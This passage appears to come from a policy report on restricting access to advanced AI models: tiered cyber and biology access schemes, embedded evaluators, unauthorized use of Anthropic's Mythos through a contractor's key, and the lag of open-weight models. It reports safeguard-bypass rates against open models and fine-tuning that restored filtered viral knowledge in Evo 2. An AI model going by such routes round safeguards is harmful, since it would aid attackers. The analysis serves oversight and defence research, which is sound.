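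- The top tier adds access like an employee's. METR is in this one.

Even METR's staff can't see customers' data, legally protected documents or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will try to share details when there is a good enough reason. Not knowing the design could seriously hinder anyone studying a model's internal workings, since it is hard to interpret a layer without knowing how it fits into the rest. The design matters less for judging whether the company follows its own safety rules.

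Clubic also reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to continue the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. It dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and says it is finalising contracts with evaluators and will announce details within weeks. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But embedded evaluators depend on staff who will talk openly,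 and Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to.

### Repeating an experiment after the model has changed

An evaluator inside a company can learn things that downloading the model's weights would not reveal, but scientists elsewhere often just want the model to stay the same from year to year. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code, within days. Researchers who had built experiments on Codex objected, and OpenAI agreed to keep it available through its research programme. This met their immediate need, but OpenAI could still decide who got access to check the published results.

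A change that the provider doesn't announce can be worse than a withdrawal, because the researcher may not notice it. Suppose a student finds in March that a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly. In June, she rewrites the instructions and gets 74%. The new instructions may be worse, or the provider may have updated the model since March. If she had a copy of the weights, she could run both sets of instructions on the same model and see whether the new ones lowered the score.

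With a hosted model, she could repeat the March test in June, which would at least show that something had changed. The fingerprints that Finlayson and colleagues found in a model's scores would help her tell whether a different result came from an update or from chance, but most providers of closed models now hide those scores. A provider can prevent the problem by giving each version a fixed name and never changing the model behind that name. Bucknall and Trager recommend this kind of stability.

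Secrecy about how a model was trained hinders research even when the model stays the same. Bucknall and Trager mention that Wei and others left a comparison between two families of OpenAI models out of a study because they couldn't tell whether the models differed only in the training they wanted to test. OpenAI later published a list matching the models in its papers to the names in its API, which one interviewee found hugely helpful.

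Providers defend much of this secrecy. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, design and training methods. Bucknall and Trager accept some of the argument, since even a model's size gives rivals a target to aim for. They suggest sharing such details only with the most trusted researchers, on condition that they keep them confidential. They admit that this could stop those researchers from publishing any result that depends on those details.

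Keeping old models available should be easier to agree on, because it reveals nothing new. The weights of a very large model fit on a few hard drives, so storing them costs almost nothing. The expense is in keeping processors ready to run them. A provider could avoid most of it by loading a retired model for a few days each month and letting researchers queue their experiments. This would be slow and would still depend on the provider staying in business and keeping its word. An independent archive could hold the weights instead, but unless it guarded them as well as the developer does, it would become the easiest place to steal them.

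## Deciding who gets access, and to how much

Someone has to decide who may use a research API, a secure data facility or an archive of old models. The usual approach is *tiered access*, which gives users different capabilities depending on who they are and what they need.

### How tiered access works

Suppose a small company tests hospitals' computer security by trying to break in, with the hospitals' permission. It wants a hosted model to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. A criminal could make the same request in the same words, so the host has to look at the customer as well as the text:

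1. Verify identity. The host checks the company's registration and the applicant's passport. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return with a new email address.
2. Judge purpose. The company describes its work and supplies evidence, such as an old test report with the client's name removed. A passport isn't enough, because criminals have them too.
3. Match capability to tier. The host relaxes only the filters that get in the way of the approved work. The testers can now get exploits, but the model still won't help them with dangerous biology.
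4. Monitor use. The host keeps a record of requests and looks for anything that doesn't fit the approved purpose, such as an attack on a bank that isn't a client.
5. Suspend. If the host finds misuse, it can move the company to a lower tier or close the account.
6. Hear appeals. The bank may have become a client last week. Ideally, someone who didn't make the original decision listens to the company's explanation.

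### NTI's framework for biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published in January by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, is the most detailed scheme for biological models. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. They propose first setting a tool's risk level, then deciding how much to ask of its users.

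Ideally, people who understand how weapons programmes work would assess each tool. Few developers can call on such people, so Carter and Butchello offer a simpler method. The developer compares the tool with a list of possible misuses for eight types of biological model. For example, someone could misuse a model that predicts a virus's properties to find changes that make it more harmful. Three features may then raise the tool's level:

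- It learned from new laboratory data instead of public data.
- It can produce working designs very different from anything in nature.
- It works across many kinds of organism.

The table combines their four levels with the examples they give:

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
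| 2 (low) | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity, but probably wouldn't work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

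Hosting a tool relaxes the requirements by one level. A student with no university affiliation could use a level 2 tool through a website but not download it. Carter and Butchello justify this partly on the grounds that the host can watch for unusual use and keep safeguards in place. They also expect hosting to widen access, because many biologists lack the processors or the skill to run a model themselves.

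The checks on users are cumulative:

- For a legitimate user, the host checks an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
- For a user with a reason, it also holds a video call or checks government identification, and looks for evidence of scientific work, such as publications.
- For a user with a specific project, it also examines the plans, perhaps by reading a grant document or contacting a colleague.

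Companies that make DNA to order already vet their customers in similar ways. When an order resembles part of a pathogen, they often require a biosafety officer's signature, which goes further than NTI's top level. The stricter check makes sense because these companies supply physical material, while a model supplies only a design.

The framework is weakest where it allows downloads of level 3 and level 4 tools, because the main barrier to sharing the file would be a licence. Carter and Butchello recommend a signed agreement instead of one accepted with a click, and suggest that developers could also let people use the weights on protected machines that block exports. Bloomfield and colleagues would require such machines for models trained on the most hazardous data, which is the safer rule for level 4 tools.

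Developers would also rate their own tools. A laboratory that wants many users has a reason to choose a low level, and two laboratories could rate the same tool differently. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that best practices for assigning levels don't exist yet and that decisions about users will depend on good faith.

### Who would run the platforms

An academic group can set up an email check, but may struggle to maintain it as students and staff leave. Video calls and project reviews take much more work. Carter and Butchello therefore want *platforms*, organisations that host tools and manage access for many developers. They discuss several candidates:

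- A funder or research network could host its members' tools. It already knows many of the users and projects, which helps with high-risk tools. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform.
- A new independent platform could host many similar tools for comparison. This would suit lower-risk tools with many users.
- Journals could host the models and data behind the papers they publish.
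- American national laboratories have the computers, lawyers and vetting staff, but some foreign scientists might find it difficult to take part.

Trust could be a problem for any of them. One interviewee said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, in case their research interests make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Platforms also need money for processors, software and legal advice. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the access rules. This would give academics a practical reason to host a model, but most journals and many funders still require open data and tools. Some developers have had to negotiate over what they could withhold.

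A few exceptions exist. Microsoft worked with a biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, on tiered access to material from a study in *Science*. The study tested whether AI-altered sequences could get past DNA companies' screening, so the full results could have helped someone evade that screening. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3 through a hosted service but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. Carter and Butchello note that commercial interests, as well as safety, often influence such decisions.

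### Project Glasswing and what replaced it

When Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it created Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to defend their own software and open-source code. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access.

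Anthropic offered Project Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology*. The newspaper compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and suggested that scarcity was also good marketing. That may be true, but the cases differ because OpenAI found little evidence of GPT-2 being misused, while Glasswing's members soon reported thousands of serious software flaws.

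On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, which had to meet security requirements first. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintained code that other organisations relied on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cites a Financial Times report that they included Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

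Glasswing no longer exists as a separate project. In October, Anthropic merged it with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser filters on less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the three tiers as they stood in early December:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
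| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and aircraft software | Organisations | 25 | None |

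Glasswing members moved to the top tier and didn't need new approval for models they already used. On 30 November, Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector teams through a government version of Amazon's cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

A customer's tier makes a great difference to what the model will do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack exercises, five times each:

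| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The same model went from completing none of the attempts to completing 68% of them because Anthropic changed its filters. If Anthropic wrongly approves someone for Red Team Access, the filters it tested will do little to stop that person. Defense Access is much safer to offer widely, although its filters still let the model complete four of 50 attacks.

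### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricts access to some of a model's functions instead of the whole model. In September 2026, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of approved testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. Other customers could use the model for ordinary work, but it would refuse advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and relax the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

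OpenAI also has a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, a technology blogger who enrolled in it, considers Anthropic's programme similar (Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). He mentions a separate Anthropic programme for life scientists.

Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, but Liu describes the later Mythos 5.1 as identical to the public Fable 5.1 except for more permissive safeguards. Ordinary customers are therefore using a model that has the restricted abilities, and filters stop them from using those abilities. This lets far more people benefit from the model, but a way around the filters would also be useful to far more people.

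### Whether unapproved people reached Mythos

Bloomberg reported in April that members of a private Discord group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used the login details of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. They reportedly built simple websites and didn't attempt any cyberattacks. At the time, Anthropic said only that it was investigating and had no sign that anyone had broken into its own systems.

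Anthropic has since acknowledged that contractors used an API key to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, which seems to confirm the central claim. The date, the contractors and the model all match, so this is probably the same incident, although the accounts differ on how the users got in. Bloomberg's source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic's account of the key neither confirms nor rules out.

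None of Anthropic's checks on Glasswing members would have stopped these people, because they came in through a contractor. A host has to control access for its own staff and suppliers as carefully as it does for customers.

### Approved accounts in the wrong hands

People who resell Claude through networks of fake accounts could also try to resell approved accounts. Identity checks make this more difficult. An individual applying to Anthropic's programme may have to show a physical identity document and take a live selfie, which is harder to do 20,000 times than creating an email address. But a reseller can pay a real security researcher to apply and then hand over the login.

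To limit the damage, Anthropic forbids members to use their access to serve customers unless it has approved the service, and in most approved services the customers can't send prompts to the model themselves. Anthropic's two upper tiers cap the number of users. If an organisation using the developer console exceeds the cap, all its users there lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Members must also let Anthropic keep records of their requests, though some organisations are exempt.

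An honest member can also be hacked. From 15 December, Anthropic will require even Defense Access members to use phishing-resistant login checks, and will stop accepting long-lived keys. Until then, members must replace their keys at least every seven days. If the contractors' key had expired that quickly, they would have lost access within a week, unless the same flaw had given them another key.

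Account takeovers become more frequent as access widens. If thieves took over one in every 1,000 members' accounts each year, a host with 200 members would see a takeover about once every five years. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need advanced cyber tools, and with 200,000 members there would be about four takeovers a week. At that scale, vetting can't prevent misuse on its own, so the host also has to notice quickly when someone starts using an approved account in unusual ways.

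### Legitimate users refused

Vetting tends to favour people who already have standing. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that the usual signs of legitimacy suit rich, established institutions and count against new or poor ones, especially in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A biologist at a small college may have no institutional email address, no grant and few publications.

A security-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with a single recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Independent researchers can't apply for this tier, whatever their skill. Anthropic offers them Defense Access, but that blocked nearly every attempt in the attack exercises, so they may have to study attack methods with another model.

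Even a two-day decision, which is fast for a vetting scheme, can come too late for a company under attack, as Hugging Face was in July, so defenders would need to apply before an attack begins.

Refused applicants can keep using Anthropic's public models and apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. While applicants for a higher tier wait, Anthropic gives them any lower tier they qualify for. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Its published rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company, so a firm that loses access in the middle of a contract may have to persuade Anthropic itself to restore it.

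### Whose defences improve

When Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, it also chose whose software would become safer first. Members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own search of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were critical or of high severity. The figures, which come from Anthropic and a survey of some members, don't show how many flaws were fixed. In June, Anthropic described checking and repairing flaws as the main bottleneck.

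The choice of members was defensible because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who could never have joined. A regional hospital with its own unusual software gains much less from these updates. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into a security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, which spreads the benefits further (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

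But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to favour some members. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, and all three sell Claude through their cloud services. Any sensible list of important software companies would include them, so their selection doesn't prove favouritism. Outsiders can't easily check the June choices, though, because Anthropic didn't publish the names. If an AI developer picks one company and not its competitors, the competitors may be more exposed to attack, which is a practical form of the worry about concentrated power.

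### The government's part

Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of advanced models before release and a cybersecurity clearing house led by the Treasury, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens*. Within weeks, the government also issued a binding export order.

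*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order shut down some versions of the model. Early testers such as Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the preview version, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access. If the Financial Times was right about its membership, ENISA had been in the programme for less than three weeks. By 27 June, the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a limited group but was still restricting Fable 5, a version meant for the public that had more safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

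So a foreign institution can pass a developer's checks and still lose access because of a decision by the American government. European agencies might reasonably conclude that they need a model they can run themselves. For the American government, the power to cut off access is an advantage of hosting a model over publishing its weights.

Existing law also applies to biological data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) generally requires scientists it funds to protect people's genetic data. Carter and Butchello add that export controls can apply to databases that are shared across borders but not public. A custodian that restricts a dataset for safety may therefore take on a legal duty it would have avoided by publishing the data.

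### A neutral board, deadlines and appeals

Bloomfield and colleagues base their proposal for pathogen data on the failings of earlier systems, including the slow NIH committees that control access to genetic data. NIH employees staff these committees, whose record suggests that expert reviewers aren't enough if applicants don't know the rules, the deadline or the reasons for a refusal.

They propose an independent *Pathogen Data Board* of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Congress would instruct it to write rules that sort new data into the Biosecurity Data Levels. Suppose a laboratory plans to measure how mutations affect a virus. The process would go like this:

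1. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist uses a simple tool from the Board to classify it.
2. An institutional or regional committee reviews the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board or a group of its members reviews the most worrying types of experiment directly.
3. A scientist who disagrees with the decision appeals to a separate, independent body, as companies already can with some decisions of the Environmental Protection Agency.

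The Board is meant to be neutral because earlier overseers often weren't. The NIH pays for much of the research it regulates and hands many decisions to committees at the scientists' own institutions. This protects academic freedom, but Bloomfield and colleagues think it leaves too many decisions to people who aren't objective about the risks. Their plan still relies on institutional committees for routine cases, so its neutrality would depend on how often the Board checked the committees' work.

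They also want rules that leave little room for personal judgement. They criticise an existing policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own draft data levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They accept that the Board would have to replace that phrase with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two committees could classify the same dataset differently.

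Some of NTI's interviewees, however, wanted flexible criteria rather than fixed rules, and one wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated check, so that good scientists with unusual careers wouldn't be shut out. Fixed rules are faster to apply, and they make refusals easier to appeal because applicants can point to the requirement they met. A custodian could approve anyone who meets the fixed criteria and send everyone else to a human reviewer.

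Deadlines also need a rule for what happens when a committee misses one, which Bloomfield and colleagues don't provide. Automatic approval would be dangerous for the most hazardous data, while automatic refusal would make the guarantee worthless. Passing the case to the Board would avoid both problems if the Board had enough staff.

Although the proposal covers only pathogen data, it is a useful standard for judging commercial language models. Anthropic publishes its criteria and gives target times for two of its three tiers. It falls short on neutrality and appeals, since it both sells the model and decides who may use its strongest functions. An industry body or a regulator could hear appeals while leaving the original decisions to the company, and could see confidential evidence that the company wouldn't want to publish.

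If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues want the NIH to write the first version of the rules, as it did for research on human subjects. They see this as a stopgap, because NIH rules usually bind only the institutions it funds. A company that paid for its own virus research could ignore them, and so could a laboratory abroad.

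## What restriction achieves when open models follow

Vetting can keep a criminal from using a hosted model, but it achieves much less once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Recent estimates of this delay for language models range from about two to seven months, depending on the ability and the measurement method.

### Measuring the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. It put the lag for January to late May 2026 at four months and 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

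For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This generous test gave a lag of four months, which rose to six when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

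Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind on the strict test. But the margins of error overlap, and the two might count as level on the generous test. Since the choice of test alone moves the estimate by two months, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

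Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune more heavily for the public ones. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, said its open model GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. But *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

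The lag also changes from day to day. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on the same date. An organisation that won't use Chinese models therefore faces nearly twice the lag.

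### The lag on cyber tasks

Open models' lag in the abilities that developers most want to restrict can be larger or smaller than their lag on a general score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on computer attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

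The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model carries out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and hadn't been a leading model at cyber tasks.

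AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. The networks also had no defenders, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. On the other hand, AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

AISI also warned that its result couldn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. By late September, Anthropic thought open models had matched Mythos Preview, about five months after its announcement (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Epoch's cyber index suggests a slightly longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

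Other measurements fall in a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models and is the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

| Source | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
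| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | Best available | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | Best available | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

These figures don't measure when an ordinary person could run such a model. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 processors. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. These hardware requirements slow down an amateur more than a criminal group, which can rent servers. The delay is also temporary,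 since Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched leading models within a year.

### Biology, where the data may be scarcer

The largest version of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA sequences, has 40 billion weights, about a seventieth as many as Kimi K3, and a university laboratory could run it. Withholding the weights of such a small model therefore gains less time if another group has the same data and can afford to train its own. But some of that data comes from slow, expensive laboratory work.

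The developers of Evo 2 and of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, published models trained without certain viral data. Both models did worse on related tasks as a result, which supports Bloomfield and colleagues' view that controlling data is useful. However, researchers later restored part of the missing ability by fine-tuning the open Evo 2 weights on viral data.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined this weakness in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Their test suite, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model understands viruses by having it predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how severe a disease a virus causes. They ran the tests on models whose developers had filtered the training data, then tried to recover what the filtering was meant to remove.

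In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored the excluded knowledge. The improvement in sequence prediction extended beyond the viruses used in the fine-tuning. A simple statistical method could also extract some relevant information from the models' internal representations without changing the weights, so a model can apparently learn something about viruses from the rest of biology.

These are tests of prediction. A higher score doesn't mean that anyone could use the model to make a dangerous virus, which would also take laboratory skill and materials. The results matter because they show how each kind of restriction could fail:

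- Filtering the training data weakens the published model, but the protection may not last if people can download both the weights and the missing data.
- Withholding the weights lets a host refuse fine-tuning on viral data and hide the model's internal numbers. It doesn't stop someone else from training a similar model.
- Withholding the data makes both fine-tuning and retraining harder. It can't do this for data that is already online.

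Filtering and withholding data therefore work better together than either does alone. If the data needed to undo the filtering stayed in a secure facility, the restriction might last until another laboratory repeated the measurements, which could take much longer than the few months typical of language models. But BioRiskEval's finding about the models' internal numbers suggests that models may gain some abilities without the restricted data.

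### Whether a few months are worth having

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. There is some evidence that defenders did this with Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing's members found many thousands of flaws, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in publicly disclosed flaws after the model was announced.

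Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws and have five months before an open model matches the restricted one. About 330 flaws will be left if they fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month, but about 770 will be left if they fix only a twentieth, in which case the delay will have helped little.

Once a capable model is openly available, publishing a security fix can help attackers if users have to wait for the update. Epoch researchers gave the open model GLM-5.3 details of a Firefox release and the public changes programmers had since made to its code, including security fixes that users didn't yet have. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model turned this information into working attacks on all six releases between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and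 cost roughly $1,000. The same approach failed on Google's Chrome browser despite about $100,000 of attempts. Mozilla closed a flaw the attacks relied on after Epoch reported it.

Delay also lets a developer decide later whether to publish a model. It can host the model for six months and then release the weights if little goes wrong, but it can't take them back once they are published. This argument holds even if the expected harm is small, provided that the developer might learn something useful in those months. It is weaker if another company is about to publish a comparable model, because the first developer's choice then matters only until that happens.

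Critics reply that restriction gains too few months and burdens the wrong people. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that American companies limit their most capable cyber models to a few hundred approved organisations, though nobody choosing those organisations can know who will be attacked next. In its view, restriction has moved the most advanced open development to China without reducing attacks. Most governments and companies may have to build their defences on open models.

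Some security firms are already preparing to switch to open models. Hacktron, which uses AI to look for software flaws, tested eight models on an open-source web application whose maintainers had recently fixed 15 flaws. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini report in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that the open models only narrowly trailed the best closed ones. The firm wanted an alternative because the US government might restrict exports of a closed model, or its developer might quietly add safeguards that interfere with the firm's work. The test covers only one small application, but these risks are a real drawback of hosted access.

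If restriction pushes people towards open models, the models they use will often have weaker safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM's developer, but government tests of earlier models also suggest weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack, and answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing, although it was far behind the leading American models.

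It is less clear that restriction drives people to open models. Mozilla counted eight open models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models, but price may explain much of their popularity. In AISI's simulated networks, a run that cost about $85 with Claude Opus cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

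Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's models in July, and the two sides draw opposite lessons from this. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

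A short lag also weakens the critics' case in one respect, because a refused customer who can download a comparable model four months later loses only four months of use. A researcher may be able to tolerate that delay, but it may be disastrous for a company under attack. The customer also waits again with each new generation of models, and so stays permanently behind customers on the approved list.

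### Evidence that would separate the two views

Much of this disagreement is about facts that companies and governments could collect:

- What share of the flaws found through early access had users actually received fixes for by the time a comparable open model appeared? A high share would support delay.
- Do attacks increase after a capable open model comes out, and do investigators find that the attackers used it? If criminals were already doing as well with older tools, or with stolen access to closed models, then the delay prevented little. Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk requires the same comparison.
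- What do refused applicants do next? Anthropic and OpenAI could survey them and find out how many switched to an open model, how many gave up, and how many would have switched anyway because of the price.
- How long is the lag on the restricted abilities themselves? Evaluators would need private tests, and would have to count from the day the first outsiders got access. An average over general benchmarks could miss a much longer delay in one dangerous skill.
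- Would the lag survive if hosts stopped distillation? If open developers depend heavily on answers from closed models, better defences could lengthen it. If they don't, it will stay short whatever the hosts do.

In biology, Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that compare models trained with and without particular kinds of data. These experiments could also measure how much public data and computing power it takes to close the gap between the models. If no amount of public data closed it, a custodian could expect restrictions on new measurements to remain effective. If a little fine-tuning on public genomes closed it, the restrictions would burden honest researchers and gain almost no time.
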